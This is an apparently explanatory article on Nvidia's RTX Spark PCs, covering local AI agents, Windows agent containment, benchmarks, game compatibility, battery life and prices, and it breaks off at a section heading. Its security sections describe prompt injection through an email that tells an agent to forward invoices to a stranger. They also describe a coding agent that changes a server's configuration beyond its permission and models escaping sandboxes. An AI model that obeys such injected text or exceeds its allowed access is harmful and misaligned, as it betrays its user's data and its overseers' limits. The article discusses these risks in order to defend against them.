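An RTX Spark laptop with 24 GB of total memory can't realistically meet the requirement, because Windows needs some of that memory. On a 32 GB machine, the owner would have to give the GPU three quarters of the memory, leaving 8 GB for Windows, the agent and everything else. A 64 GB laptop should qualify as it is if, like the ProArt P16, it reserves about half its memory for graphics. For someone buying an RTX Spark PC mainly to run agents, 64 GB is probably the sensible minimum.

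### Using several PCs at home

PAIR (Personal AI Router) is a free Nvidia tool for households with more than one PC. It finds compatible machines on the home network and sends each request to one that has capacity, using Ollama or LM Studio. In the mailbox example, a desktop in another room could handle half the messages while the laptop handled the rest. The owner could also move all the AI work to the desktop and play a game on the laptop.

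PAIR distributes separate requests, so it doesn't combine the memory of two PCs to run a larger model. It also helps little with a job in which each step depends on the previous result. Sorting mail suits it well because the model can usually process each message separately.

Nvidia released a beta version in September for Windows, macOS and Linux. Supported hardware includes GeForce RTX 20 cards and newer, the DGX Spark and Apple's M4 chips. RTX Spark wasn't on the list, but it wasn't on sale yet, and it would be strange for Nvidia to leave out its own PC for agents. Every PC that takes part receives some of the user's text, so an old family computer with malware could expose private messages even if nothing went to a cloud model.

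### How Windows confines an agent

Nvidia said in a September post that a "new Windows Agent framework" lets agents run safely in the background. Microsoft describes a group of features for containment, identity and management, rather than a single program. The containment features are the furthest along.

Its main component is Microsoft Execution Containers, or MXC. A container here is a restricted environment that lets a program use only what a written policy allows. The agent's developer lists the permitted files and network destinations in JSON, a structured text format, or through a software kit, according to InfoQ (2026), and Windows enforces the list. The agent can't control the policy, so neither it nor any code it writes can grant itself more access.

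*Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft's October 7 announcement, gives the example of a coding agent updating a website. The agent is allowed to change the site's files and read the server's configuration, but not to change that configuration. Without a container, it might do so anyway because that was the quickest way to finish, and take the site down. If the agent runs in a container, Windows should block the change regardless of the agent's reasoning.

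Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes two main kinds of container. Process isolation is quick and light, and suits code that a model has just written. Session isolation gives the agent its own Windows account and keeps it away from the user's desktop, clipboard and keyboard input. It suits long jobs that run alongside the user's work. However, Microsoft planned to support only non-interactive sessions at first. That would rule out agents that look at the screen and operate a mouse, such as the one that H Company was developing for RTX PCs, according to Nvidia in June.

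Microsoft also acknowledges that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes (restricted environments like these), so it is developing small virtual machines, which use the processor's hardware to separate an agent from the rest of the PC. They were still experimental in October, according to CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026).

MXC is new. On the GitHub page for the June preview, Microsoft warned that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". Some policies allowed too much, and developers couldn't yet restrict an agent to particular websites on Windows. Microsoft released version 1.0 four months later and evidently considers it ready for general use, but CodeReport Global cautions that a general release is not an independent security certification.

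Containment also depends on developers adopting it. On October 9, a week before the first laptops went on sale, Millward listed OpenClaw, LM Studio, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex among the programs that supported MXC. Support was still to come from Hermes Agent and Perplexity, two of the three agents Nvidia had promoted in September.

Companies have more control over agents than home users do. Their administrators can limit access to files and networks through Intune, Microsoft's service for managing work computers. In mid-November, Microsoft was rolling out these policies for supported agents only (Microsoft, 2026). It was also testing a way to cut off a PC from company resources if the PC runs a banned agent. Home users rely mostly on developers to choose sensible limits.

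The identity features are meant to show whether a person or an agent did something. If both use the same account, the records may not show which of them deleted a file. Microsoft began experimenting with separate accounts for agents in October 2025, off by default, and session isolation now works in a similar way. For agents that run in the user's own session, Microsoft wants Entra, its sign-in service for organisations, to distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. In October it promised this "soon", and its agent platform page still describes it as a future feature.

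### What OpenShell adds

OpenShell is Nvidia's free, open-source software for running agents in a sandbox. On Windows it is built on MXC, so it adds to Microsoft's containment. Nvidia compares it to browser tabs because each agent session is separate and OpenShell checks permissions before an agent acts.

The rules are in a text file. Nvidia says OpenShell denies everything by default, so an agent can do only what the file allows. The user or developer can change the rules while the agent is running, and OpenShell records what the agent does. OpenShell can also set network rules for each program. In the mailbox example, the mail tool could reach the mail provider's server while every other tool stayed offline.

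The largest difference from MXC is the privacy router, which chooses between local and cloud models and disguises personal details in cloud requests. It will probably disguise names and account numbers better than personal circumstances, since a detailed description of someone's illness or divorce may identify them without a name.

It isn't clear how finished the Windows version of OpenShell is. Nvidia said in June that it was coming, and Millward's October list includes OpenShell among the software that supports MXC. Nvidia's documentation covers version 0.1.x, a number developers usually give to early software, although Nvidia also promises a stable schedule of releases.

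| Part | What it permits | What it blocks | Who sets the rule | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXC process isolation | Listed files and network destinations | Other files and destinations | Developer or company administrator | Released October 7 |
| MXC session isolation | Work in a separate Windows account | The user's desktop, clipboard and input | Developer or company administrator | Offered as part of MXC |
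| Entra identity for agents | Telling an agent's actions from a person's | Nothing by itself | Company administrator | Release not confirmed |
| Intune policies for MXC | Files and networks the company approves | Other files and networks | Company administrator | Rolling out since mid-November |
| OpenShell | Actions allowed in its policy file | Everything else | User, developer or company | Early version; reported to support MXC in October |

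### How private is a local agent?

A local model protects privacy more for an agent than for a chatbot, because a cloud agent that sorts a mailbox sends the text of every message it reads to an AI company. Microsoft's *Building the next generation of devices for developers* (2026) makes a similar case for the company's RTX Spark desktop, which lets programmers keep more of their models and data on their own machine.

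But a local agent often works with online accounts. To read and label email, for example, it has to connect to the mail provider, which still stores the messages. In one of Nvidia's examples for Portable Computer, the agent analyses a company's sign-up figures on the PC, where the raw data stays, and then posts its findings to Slack, an online chat service.

An agent that remembers things between sessions builds up a record of its owner's life or work. If that record is stored locally, anyone who gets into the PC may be able to read it. Microsoft's desktop comes with BitLocker, which encrypts the drive. That helps if a thief takes the machine while it is switched off, but it does little against malware running while the owner is signed in.

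### Misleading messages and costly mistakes

Security researchers' best-known criticism of agents is that they are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read. An email might tell the agent to forward the user's latest invoices to a stranger. The model receives both the user's request and the email as text, and no model can reliably tell which instructions to follow. Running the model locally doesn't prevent this, because it still reads the same email.

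A sandbox helps only partly. It can stop the agent from opening unrelated files or contacting the attacker's website. But an agent that sorts mail needs access to the mail account, and if that access includes sending messages, the agent can email the stolen invoices out without violating the sandbox's policy. CodeReport Global makes the same point about online services in general, noting that MXC can control whether a program connects to GitHub but not what the program changes after logging in. The user has to set that limit in the account itself, for example by letting the agent read and label messages but not send or delete them.

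Researchers also worry that add-ons, which are skills or tools written by other people, may contain harmful code or hidden instructions. A large community that shares add-ons gives attackers more chances to spread a harmful one. Developers can limit the damage by putting add-ons inside an MXC container too.

Microsoft and Nvidia mainly reply that the limits have to come from outside the model, and they don't claim that models will always behave as intended. Microsoft also says its Defender antivirus software protects against prompt injection in real time, including for home users. This should catch some attacks but probably not all, because attackers can keep rewording their instructions.

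The approach has some support from security professionals. *Nvidia Has The Right Idea On Advancing AI Agent Security* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Victor Wieczorek of the security firm GuidePoint: "we need more of what Nvidia is doing". He was referring to Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines software with a hardware design to enforce limits on agents, though he thought many businesses might not benefit immediately. *NVIDIA And Microsoft Unveil RTX Spark, A 1-Petaflop AI PC Platform* (Chowdhry) reports that OpenClaw's chief architect and the head of Nous Research also praised RTX Spark's security, but they are Nvidia's launch partners.

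An agent can also do harm without an attacker. If each step of a ten-step job has a 95% chance of succeeding, the whole job has only about a 60% chance, unless the agent notices and corrects its errors. The tests by StorageReview and Ivanov don't measure this because they used separate prompts and short tasks. The agent tests in MLPerf Client v2.0 are closer to multi-step jobs.

Microsoft says that human confirmation "can remain part of the workflow" for sensitive actions, but the agent's developer and the user decide whether it does. Confirmation conflicts with one of Nvidia's main selling points, an agent that keeps working on a desktop at home while its owner is out. An agent that waits for approval before every important step may get little done in that time, but without approval steps nobody is there to catch its mistakes. A reasonable compromise is to let it work alone on tasks that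 are easy to undo. For example, it can label emails all day, since a wrong label takes a few seconds to fix, and leave deletions for its owner to approve.

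## How well does it run ordinary programs and games, on mains power and on battery?

RTX Spark laptops are fast at jobs that rely on many processor cores or the graphics processor. On jobs that depend on a single core, they are about a quarter slower than recent MacBooks. Most Windows programs run on them, many through Microsoft's emulator, but some online games still don't work. A full charge may last a working day of light use, or less than two hours of a demanding game.

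### Single-core and multi-core speed

Processor tests usually give two scores. The single-core score measures how fast one core works alone, which matters for everyday tasks such as loading a web page, because programs often can't divide that work. The multi-core score measures how fast all the cores work together, which matters for jobs that programs can split into many parts, such as 3D rendering.

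Reviewers of the finished laptops also found the chip's single-core performance weak. Chiappetta lists low single-thread scores as a drawback and multi-core performance as a strength. In *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra review*, Hellard (2026) writes that low single-core performance and mediocre battery life held back what could have been a "game-changing" laptop. Tom's Guide declares Apple the winner of "the CPU war" in the headline of *I benchmarked Nvidia's RTX Spark*.

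The table compares single-core scores in Cinebench 2026, which renders a 3D scene, and Geekbench 6, which runs a mixture of short tasks. Notebookcheck published the Cinebench scores and, in June, the rivals' Geekbench scores. AppleInsider reported the N1X's Geekbench score. Both N1X scores come from prerelease hardware.

| Chip | Cinebench 2026, one core | Geekbench 6, one core |
|---|---|---|
| Apple M5 Max | 736 | 4,335 |
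| Qualcomm Snapdragon X2 (X2E-94-100) | 639 | 3,826 |
| Intel Core Ultra 9 290HX Plus | – | 3,147 |
| Nvidia N1X, prerelease | 540 | 3,096 |
| Intel Core Ultra X9 388H | 533 | – |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 468 | – |

The N1X is 27% slower than the M5 Max in Cinebench and 29% slower in Geekbench. It is well behind Qualcomm's chip, about level with Intel's and 15% ahead of AMD's. Notebookcheck warned that the Surface it listed was running unfinished firmware, which misreported the chip's clock speed as 1.01 GHz. But the two tests gave similar results, and reviewers still complained about single-core speed in October and November, so the finished firmware probably didn't change much.

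AppleInsider points out that the N1X's single-core score is almost the same as the M3 Max's, which Apple released in 2023. Going by the Cinebench scores, a single-core job that takes an M5 Max one second would take the N1X about 1.4 seconds. Few people would notice the difference once, but it adds up over a day of opening files and web pages.

The chip does better when a program uses all its cores. In the Geekbench 6 result AppleInsider reported, its multi-core score of 18,837 was 8% above the ordinary M5's 17,465 but 10% below the M3 Max's. Notebookcheck found the chip almost a third slower than the M5 Pro and M5 Max, and nearly level with Intel's 290HX Plus.

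Leaked results from Geekbench 7, a newer version with a different scale, also cover the smaller N1X. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA RTX Spark Leak Shows 20 Core Model* gives these scores:

| Chip | Geekbench 7, one core | Geekbench 7, all cores |
|---|---|---|
| Apple M4 Max, 14 cores | 3,404 | 25,957 |
| N1X, 20 cores | 2,570 | 23,126 |
| N1X, 18 cores | 2,541 | 21,776 |

The 18-core version is only 1% slower than the larger version on one core and 6% slower on all cores, so processor speed should matter little to a buyer choosing between them. According to TweakTown's *RTX Spark multi-core CPU benchmarks outperform AMD's 'Strix Halo'*, the larger version also beat AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 and Intel's Core Ultra 9 275HX. These results deserve some caution because Notebookcheck thought both machines were engineering samples and reported that the listings had disappeared from Geekbench's website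 by August 9.

Compiling software, or turning source code into a program, is a more practical test. It suits a chip with many cores because each core can work on different files. Sohail's *RTX Spark Gives Decent First Impression Of Its Performance In Developer Workloads* reports that a prerelease machine was 54% faster than Apple's M5 with the Clang compiler and marginally slower than the basic M5 Pro. It also beat the Ryzen AI Max+ 395. Intel's Core Ultra 9 285HX was slightly faster, but Digital Citizen's *RTX Spark benchmark gives Nvidia a strong first showing* notes that the Intel chip uses a lot of power and usually goes into larger laptops with heavier cooling.

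### Office work, video and 3D

Killian found HP's OmniBook Ultra 16 "underwhelming" in web and office programs, which is consistent with the single-core scores. These programs also make little use of the large GPU, the chip's most unusual part, so people who mostly browse and write documents gain little from it.

Video editing uses much more of the chip. To export a film, an editing program decodes the original clips, applies effects and colour changes, and encodes the result. The N1X's video circuits do the decoding and encoding, and the GPU can handle many of the effects, but the program has to be written to use them. At a prerelease demonstration attended by Windows Central, a version of Adobe Premiere Pro optimised for RTX Spark rendered a scene much faster. The native version of Premiere was still a beta on launch day, so early buyers may not have seen the same speed with the standard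 version.

According to Windows Central's *Absolutely everything I learned while testing RTX Spark for a week*, Blender's developers have also optimised the free 3D program for the chip. Blender can render images using an Nvidia GPU's ray-tracing units, and it works best when the whole scene fits in memory that the GPU can reach quickly. A laptop GeForce RTX 5070 has 8 GB, so an RTX Spark laptop with 64 or 128 GB can render much larger scenes without moving data back and forth. A separate graphics card may still finish a small scene sooner.

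Reviewers disagree on how the GPU compares with Apple's best. Barr (2026), in *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra Review*, tested the 20-core version with 128 GB and found it slower than an M5 Max MacBook Pro in raw calculation on the CPU and the GPU. But Tom's Guide reported that Nvidia's GPU "broke my testing charts". Both can be right, because a chip with less raw speed may still be faster in programs that use Nvidia's ray-tracing units or CUDA. TechRadar's *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra review* calls the graphics performance "very good" but recommends the laptop only to creative professionals who need that power and use local AI a lot.

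### How Windows runs programs written for Intel and AMD

Prism, the translator in Windows, converts blocks of x86 instructions into equivalent Arm instructions while a program is running. It keeps the translated blocks, so it doesn't have to translate a loop again each time the program repeats it. Windows' own libraries are already in Arm code, so the program can call them with little loss of speed.

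The translated Arm version is often slower than the original. One reason is that x86 processors, unlike Arm processors, guarantee that changes to memory become visible to other cores in a strict order. Prism has to preserve that order to be safe, which can take extra or slower instructions. Nvidia manager Aevermann told PC Gamer that the company had designed RTX Spark knowing how Prism works (*Developers are creating Arm game ports, wholly Arm-native versions, and Prism-optimised updates*).

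Developers can avoid some or all of this cost. NVIDIA's *Port Your Windows Application to RTX Spark* describes three ways to offer a program on the chip:

| Method | What the developer does | What runs through Prism |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation | Nothing | All of the program's own code |
| ARM64EC | Converts the parts where speed matters most | The remaining x86 parts |
| Full ARM64 | Converts everything | Nothing |

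ARM64EC is useful for programs that rely on old plug-ins. For example, the developer of a music program could convert the program itself and still let customers load x86 instrument plug-ins that are no longer updated. Nvidia advises developers to start with emulation and convert code only where speed or compatibility requires it, so many programs may stay partly or wholly emulated for years.

Translation also makes some programs slower to start. Barr found that heavy programs, especially games, took longer to load than on an x86 PC, and not only the first time. Prism can reuse code it has already translated, but some games may create or unpack new code every time they start, which Prism would then have to translate.

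### Why some games lose more speed than others

In a game, the CPU works out what happens, such as where each character moves, and prepares a list of things to draw. The GPU then draws them. Prism affects only the CPU's work, because Nvidia's driver converts drawing commands into the GPU's own instructions on any Windows PC. The CPU and GPU usually work on different frames at the same time, so the slower one sets the frame rate.

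Suppose that Prism makes the processor's work take 25% longer, a figure chosen only for illustration:

| Example game | GPU time per frame | CPU time, native | CPU time, translated | Frames a second, native | Frames a second, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy graphics | 16 ms | 8 ms | 10 ms | 63 | 63 |
| Heavy simulation | 8 ms | 12 ms | 15 ms | 83 | 67 |
| Heavy graphics, with AI upscaling | 9 ms | 8 ms | 10 ms | 111 | 100 |

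The first game loses no speed because the GPU is still the slower part. The second, perhaps a strategy game with thousands of units, loses a fifth of its speed. In the third case, the first game draws a smaller image and enlarges it, which speeds up the GPU so much that the translated processor code now limits the game's speed. Upscaling still helps a lot, but it can expose a slowdown from translation.

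Nvidia makes the same distinction. Aevermann said that "you wouldn't expect much effect" in games limited by the GPU, and expected them to run at least as well as on an RTX 5070. PC Gamer more cautiously wrote that the chip could be faster than, slower than or level with the RTX 5070, depending on whether a game is native or emulated.

"RTX 5070" can mean a desktop card or a laptop chip. The desktop card has as many cores as the larger N1X but can use up to 250 W. The laptop version has only 4,608 cores and uses much less power. Tom's Hardware, reporting on a reader's tests of a 24 GB Surface prototype, compares the N1X with the laptop version. That is the more plausible match, because the N1X gets at most 80 W in a laptop.

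Early demonstrations fit this explanation. In PC Gamer's *This is me playing Alan Wake 2's native Arm build*, a reporter played that game in native Arm code on a prerelease Surface, and *Pragmata* and *Indiana Jones and the Great Circle* through Prism. All three ran smoothly, with no real difference between native and translated code. But *Alan Wake 2* is one of the most graphically demanding PC games, and someone watched to make sure the reporter didn't change the settings. Testing how much Prism slows games down would require a processor-heavy game.

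Average frame rates can also hide stutter, so testers look at the "1% lows", the frame rate during the slowest 1% of frames. A game might average 60 frames a second but drop to 20 whenever Prism has to translate new code. Gizmodo reported that Prism had been modified to improve these lows, and its reporter saw no stuttering in prerelease demonstrations. SolidWorks, a 3D design program, also ran smoothly through Prism while the reporter rotated and enlarged a model of a car.

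### What still doesn't run

Microsoft has worked on compatibility for years, and in August it promoted the range of programs that now run on Arm. Windows Latest (2026) mentions MATLAB, the plagiarism checker Turnitin and Safe Exam Browser, which schools use to lock down computers during tests. It argues that customers' doubts are now the bigger problem, because people who had problems with an early Snapdragon laptop in 2024 may not have followed the improvements since.

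According to Notebookcheck, some older business programs and some games still run poorly through Prism or not at all. Drivers are a common cause, because they run in the kernel, the core of Windows, and Prism translates only ordinary programs outside it. An old scanner, audio interface or security key may therefore not work on an RTX Spark PC unless its maker has released an Arm driver.

Anti-cheat software causes the same problem in online games. The strictest systems install a kernel driver to spot cheating programs that hide from ordinary software. Microsoft (2024) told game developers that its emulation didn't support these drivers. The game might run perfectly through Prism, but its anti-cheat system can't start, so the player can't join a match. Tom's Hardware compares this with gaming on Linux, where games such as *Fortnite* and *Valorant* won't start for a similar reason.

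In June, Nvidia promised journalists full support for the anti-cheat systems BattlEye, Easy Anti-Cheat and NetEase's on launch day, according to MySmartPrice's *Hands-On with Gaming on NVIDIA’s RTX Spark Laptops at Computex 2026*. Tom's Hardware reported a broader promise covering all major anti-cheat systems and copy protection such as Denuvo, and Gizmodo mentioned support for some of Tencent's multiplayer games. However, Chiappetta still listed "some anti-cheat incompatibility" as a drawback the day before sales began, so Nvidia had not kept the broader promise by then. Even when an anti-cheat company releases an Arm version, the developers of each game may have to add and test it.

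Lists of "compatible" games don't settle which ones are native. Campbell, in *Nvidia RTX Spark gains “native anti-cheat” support for Windows in many games*, quotes one from Microsoft that includes *Pragmata*, which PC Gamer had played through Prism. The table shows what Nvidia, Microsoft and journalists have revealed about some of the best-known games:

| Game | Native Arm version? | What is known |
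|---|---|---|
| *Alan Wake 2* | Yes | PC Gamer played a prerelease build; on Microsoft's list |
| *Pragmata* | Not in the demonstration | Ran through Prism; on Microsoft's list |
| *Indiana Jones and the Great Circle* | Not in the demonstration | Ran through Prism with ray tracing |
| *Fortnite* | Not clear | Nvidia demonstrated it with Easy Anti-Cheat support promised |
| *Naraka: Bladepoint* | Not clear | Nvidia demonstrated it; on Microsoft's list |
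| *War Thunder* | Not clear | On Microsoft's list |
| *PUBG: Battlegrounds* | Not clear | Microsoft said it would join the list |
| *Anno 117: Pax Romana* | Not clear | Ubisoft is bringing it to RTX Spark |

The *Anno 117* entry comes from Nvidia's own post about publishers, where the game's executive producer calls its performance on the chip "genuinely impressive". Only *Alan Wake 2* definitely has a native version, and the demonstration doesn't show when customers could download it.

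More big games may get native versions, since Nvidia told Gizmodo that it would push for them. Capcom and Remedy have already solved some of the problems involved by making Arm versions of some games for Apple's computers, though those versions won't run on Windows. Qualcomm's earlier work with games such as *Hogwarts Legacy* and *Stellaris* is more useful because it was for Windows on Arm.

### What does 100 frames a second mean?

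Nvidia advertises 100 frames a second at 1440p (2,560 by 1,440 pixels) with ray tracing and DLSS. DLSS is a group of Nvidia AI methods, two of which raise the frame rate in very different ways.

The first, upscaling, makes each frame easier to draw. In the usual "Quality" mode, the GPU renders about 1,707 by 960 pixels, or 44% of the pixels in the full image, and a model fills in the rest. In "Performance" mode, it renders 1,280 by 720, or a quarter of them. The game itself runs faster and responds to the player sooner, though fine details may shimmer or look soft.

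The second, frame generation, creates extra frames between the ones the game has rendered. The motion looks smoother, but the game doesn't run any faster. Suppose a player clicks to fire. The game can react only when it calculates its next frame, and the generated frames in between merely show intermediate positions. A display rate of 100 frames a second can therefore hide very different response times:

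| Generated frames per rendered frame | Rendered frames a second | Time between rendered frames |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 ms |
| One | 50 | 20 ms |
| Two | 33 | 30 ms |
| Three | 25 | 40 ms |

Frame generation adds a little delay. The GPU needs two rendered frames to create one between them, so it holds back the newer frame while it shows the generated one. Nvidia's Reflex, which the company also promises for RTX Spark, shortens the delay by stopping the processor from preparing frames too far ahead, but the game still checks for clicks no more often than it renders frames.

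With upscaling in Performance mode and three generated frames for each rendered one, the GPU would render a quarter of the pixels in a quarter of the frames, and AI would generate the other 15 of every 16 pixels. Nvidia could truthfully describe the result as 100 frames a second at 1440p. A fast shooter would still feel much as it does at 25 frames a second, but a slow adventure game might be perfectly enjoyable.

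Memory bandwidth makes 100 fully rendered frames a second difficult on this chip. At 300 GB a second, the N1X can move at most 3 GB for each frame, and the CPU needs some of that. A desktop RTX 5070 could move 6.7 GB. Ray tracing uses a lot of bandwidth because rays hit many different objects, whose data may be anywhere in memory. The N1X could therefore plausibly reach Nvidia's number with frame generation, but probably not without it in the most demanding games.

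An owner can check how much of a game's frame rate comes from frame generation by turning the feature off and comparing, but Nvidia's supervised demonstrations can't settle this. If the rate falls from 100 frames per second to a little over 50, about half of the frames were generated. A fair benchmark would report both rates and the upscaling mode.

### Why reviewers disagree about games

The verdicts on gaming range from disappointed to delighted:

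| Reviewer | What was tested | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | Surface Laptop Ultra, 20-core N1X | Gaming "isn't its strong suit" |
| Barr | Surface Laptop Ultra, 20-core N1X, 128 GB | Strong performance, but some games load slowly |
| Chiappetta | N1X laptop | "Class-leading" GPU performance, some anti-cheat failures |
| Tom's Guide | RTX Spark laptop | GPU went off the top of its charts |
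| TechRadar | RTX Spark, for more than a week | Impressed by its gaming power |

Tom's Hardware tested the top version of the chip, so its doubts aren't explained by a weaker model. It called its gaming results "first impressions". TechRadar's *I've been testing Nvidia's RTX Spark chip* is enthusiastic about how much power fits into a small space.

The reviewers may have been comparing the N1X with different laptops. It has an exceptionally large GPU for a thin laptop without a separate graphics card, but it has slower memory and less power than a gaming laptop and has to translate most games. Testers who turn on frame generation will also get much higher frame rates than those who leave it off, and people who play mostly competitive shooters will run into anti-cheat problems that fans of single-player games may never see.

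An x86 laptop with a separate Nvidia card is the safer choice for someone who mainly wants to play games, because almost every PC game was written for that kind of machine. RTX Spark makes more sense for someone who needs it for other work and also plays games.

### How long the battery lasts

The limits follow from simple division. Lenovo's Yoga Pro 9n has a 92.5 watt-hour battery, which can supply 92.5 W for an hour. If the chip used its full 80 W and the rest of the laptop used nothing:

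**92.5 Wh ÷ 80 W = 1.16 hours, or about 69 minutes**

The real figure would be lower because the screen, the memory and the storage drive also need power. For the same battery to last 12 hours, the whole laptop would have to average 7.7 W, less than a tenth of the chip's maximum. ASUS announced a slightly larger battery of 99.9 Wh, according to Notebookcheck's *Asus unveils RTX Spark MacBook Pro rivals*. The table shows how long each would last at different rates:

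| Average use by the whole laptop | 92.5 Wh battery | 99.9 Wh battery |
|---|---|---|
| 80 W | 1 h 9 min | 1 h 15 min |
| 45 W | 2 h 3 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 20 W | 4 h 38 min | 5 h |
| 10 W | 9 h 15 min | 10 h |

Both batteries are already close to the airlines' 100 Wh threshold, so laptop makers have to reduce the computer's power use to get longer battery life.

Hunt (2026), in *Ray tracing ate 10% of my battery every 10 minutes*, provides a useful real example from a Lenovo Pro 9n. At that rate, a full charge would last 100 minutes. It also shows how much power the laptop was using:

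**10% of 92.5 Wh ÷ one sixth of an hour = about 56 W**

That includes the screen and everything else, so the chip must have been using much less than 80 W. Lenovo may have set a lower limit, or the game may not have needed more power. Either way, the battery is unlikely to last a whole flight while running a game like this.

Reviewers' opinions of battery life in light use are mixed. Barr thought the Surface Laptop Ultra could get through a working day. To last eight hours on a battery the size of Lenovo's, it would have to average less than 12 W. Chiappetta called the chip's battery life "decent", but Hellard found the Surface's "mediocre", and Killian used the same word for HP's laptop. TechRadar called it "disappointing" in the Surface and "drastically shorter" than a MacBook Pro's. These opinions are more compatible than they sound, since a laptop can last through a day of documents and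 email and still have much shorter battery life than Apple's.

Microsoft's battery test of the Surface is among the easiest for a laptop. In September, the company played a 1080p video file at 24 frames a second until the battery ran out. The chip's video circuits handle most of the playback, so the CPU and GPU cores have little to do. The test used a preproduction machine with 64 GB of memory and the full 6,144-core GPU. Its screen was set to 150 nits, which is comfortable indoors but dim near a sunny window. The laptop was connected to Wi-Fi but didn't stream the video. Someone who works in a browser with many tabs open should expect shorter battery life.

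Local AI can drain the battery as quickly as a game because it also keeps the GPU and memory busy. If the laptop averaged 50 W while an agent spent 13 minutes sorting 200 emails, the job would use about 11 Wh, or 12% of the Lenovo's battery. A laptop running an agent in the background all day needs to be plugged in.

### Is it as fast without the charger?

Nvidia says RTX Spark laptops run at the same speed on battery as on mains power. In October, a sceptical Tom's Guide reviewer tested this claim and was "swiftly proven wrong" (*I didn’t believe an Nvidia RTX Spark laptop would have the same*). Barr also listed strong performance on battery among the Surface's advantages.

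The chip's modest power limit makes this possible, because a battery can supply 80 W much more easily than the 200 W or more that a powerful gaming laptop may use when plugged in, mostly for its graphics card. Supplying that much would drain a 99.9 Wh battery in under half an hour and put a lot of strain on it, so such laptops slow down a great deal when unplugged.

Running at full speed on battery is useful for someone who edits video on a train or has to give a demonstration in a meeting room. It also uses full power, so an owner who wants a charge to last may prefer a slower power mode in Windows. Other laptop makers may set different limits for battery use, so one successful test doesn't prove that every RTX Spark laptop keeps its full speed when unplugged.

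### Heat and noise

Heat and noise depend on the laptop at least as much as on the chip. Killian found HP's 16-inch OmniBook Ultra "cool and quiet", but Tom's Guide's *I tested 6 RTX Spark laptops for gaming*, which covers machines tried before release, describes the 14-inch ASUS ProArt P14 as "loud under load". A smaller case has less room for fans and metal fins, so the fans have to spin faster to remove the same heat.

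Tom's Guide ranked HP's laptop first and put ASUS's ProArt P14 below the MSI and Lenovo models. It judged how the laptops are built, including their keyboards and cooling, not how fast the chip runs in each. ASUS may have adjusted the P14's fans before it went on sale.

A useful noise test would give the sound level in decibels at a stated distance, rather than just calling the laptop "quiet" or "loud". It would also give the chip's power use after perhaps half an hour, because a maker can make a laptop quieter by letting it run more slowly. Both numbers, from a review of the exact model, would help buyers who plan long renders or AI jobs.

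## What do the machines cost, and what does the price buy?

RTX Spark laptops start at $2,599.99 in the United States for the 18-core N1X with 24 GB of memory. A machine with the 20-core chip and 128 GB can run a 120-billion-parameter model and costs about $6,000. Much of the difference comes from memory, which has become scarce and expensive because AI data centres need so much of it. AMD machines with 128 GB cost far less, and cloud models are cheaper for anyone who doesn't keep the PC busy for most of the day.

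### Prices in October and November

The laptop prices below are from the preorder period in early October. The desktop prices are from the makers' US online stores on November 28, as reported in Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026).

| Machine | Configuration | US price |
|---|---|---|
| Surface Laptop Ultra | 18-core, 24 GB, 512 GB storage | $2,599.99 |
| ASUS ProArt P14 | 18-core, 24 GB | $2,599.99 |
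| Surface Laptop Ultra | 20-core, 32 GB, 1 TB storage | $3,699.99 |
| Dell XPS 16 Creator Edition | Entry model | $3,799 |
| Surface Laptop Ultra | 20-core, 128 GB, 1 TB storage | $5,899.99 |
| ASUS ProArt P16 | 20-core, 128 GB | About $6,000 |
| Surface RTX Spark Dev Box (desktop) | 20-core, 128 GB, 2 TB storage | $5,999.99 |
| Dell Creator Edition Desktop | 20-core, 128 GB, 2 TB storage | $7,590 |

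Windows Central's *Surface Laptop Ultra with RTX Spark preorders are live* lists the Surface laptop's configurations, and Hunt gives the price of Dell's laptop. GamesRadar+'s *The cheapest Nvidia RTX Spark gaming laptops are $2,599.99* confirms that both entry models use the 18-core chip.

Moving up from the cheapest Surface to the next one in the table costs $1,100. That buys two more processor cores, 1,024 more CUDA cores, 8 GB more memory and twice the storage. The 24 GB model comes with Windows 11 Home, and all the others come with Pro. The smaller chip should be at most 17% slower, so this is a lot to pay for performance alone. For local AI, the extra 8 GB matters more because it can make room for a 27-billion-parameter model, which doesn't fit comfortably in 24 GB. Windows Central recommends the $3,699.99 version as the starting point for most advanced users.

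Microsoft's desktop, which Voltgrid News found in stock on November 28, costs only $100 more than the Surface laptop with the same chip and memory. Campbell (2026) balked at the desktop's price in *Microsoft's Surface RTX Spark Dev Box costs an eye-watering $6,000*. The desktop has twice the storage and can run the chip at higher power, but the laptop comes with a screen, a keyboard and a battery. Anyone who doesn't need a machine that runs at full load all day gets more for the money from the laptop.

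Dell charges $1,590 more than Microsoft for a desktop with the same chip, memory and storage capacity. Choosing a smaller drive takes about $400 off Dell's price, but it is still well above Microsoft's. The choice of maker therefore affects the price of a 128 GB desktop more than almost any option on the order form.

On November 25, *Save $200 with surprising deals on new Nvidia RTX Spark-powered Asus ProArt* (Roach, 2026) reported $200 off the 24 GB and 32 GB versions of the ProArt P14, which would bring the entry model to about $2,400. It was the week of Black Friday, when American shops discount almost everything, so the offer may be a poor guide to demand.

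European buyers pay more than American buyers. The ProArt laptops start at €2,999 in Germany, according to Brecher's *Asus ProArt P14 und P16 starten mit RTX Spark ab 2.999 Euro*. Part of the gap is tax, because German prices include 19% VAT and American prices exclude sales tax.

### How the prices compare with the forecasts

Notebookcheck's *Nvidia RTX Spark laptop prices tipped* reported a June estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley that N1X laptops would cost at least $2,899 and that laptops with the simpler N1 would start at $1,799. The cheapest N1X laptop costs $300 less than the bank's N1X minimum. But the analysts probably had the 20-core chip in mind, because Nvidia had described only that chip in June, and the cheapest Surface with it costs $800 more than their minimum.

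Windows Central's September guess was less accurate. It expected the 18-core version to allow laptops closer to $2,000, but the first ones cost $600 more than that. None of the October laptops uses the N1, so nothing in the range is close to $1,799 yet.

### Why memory costs so much

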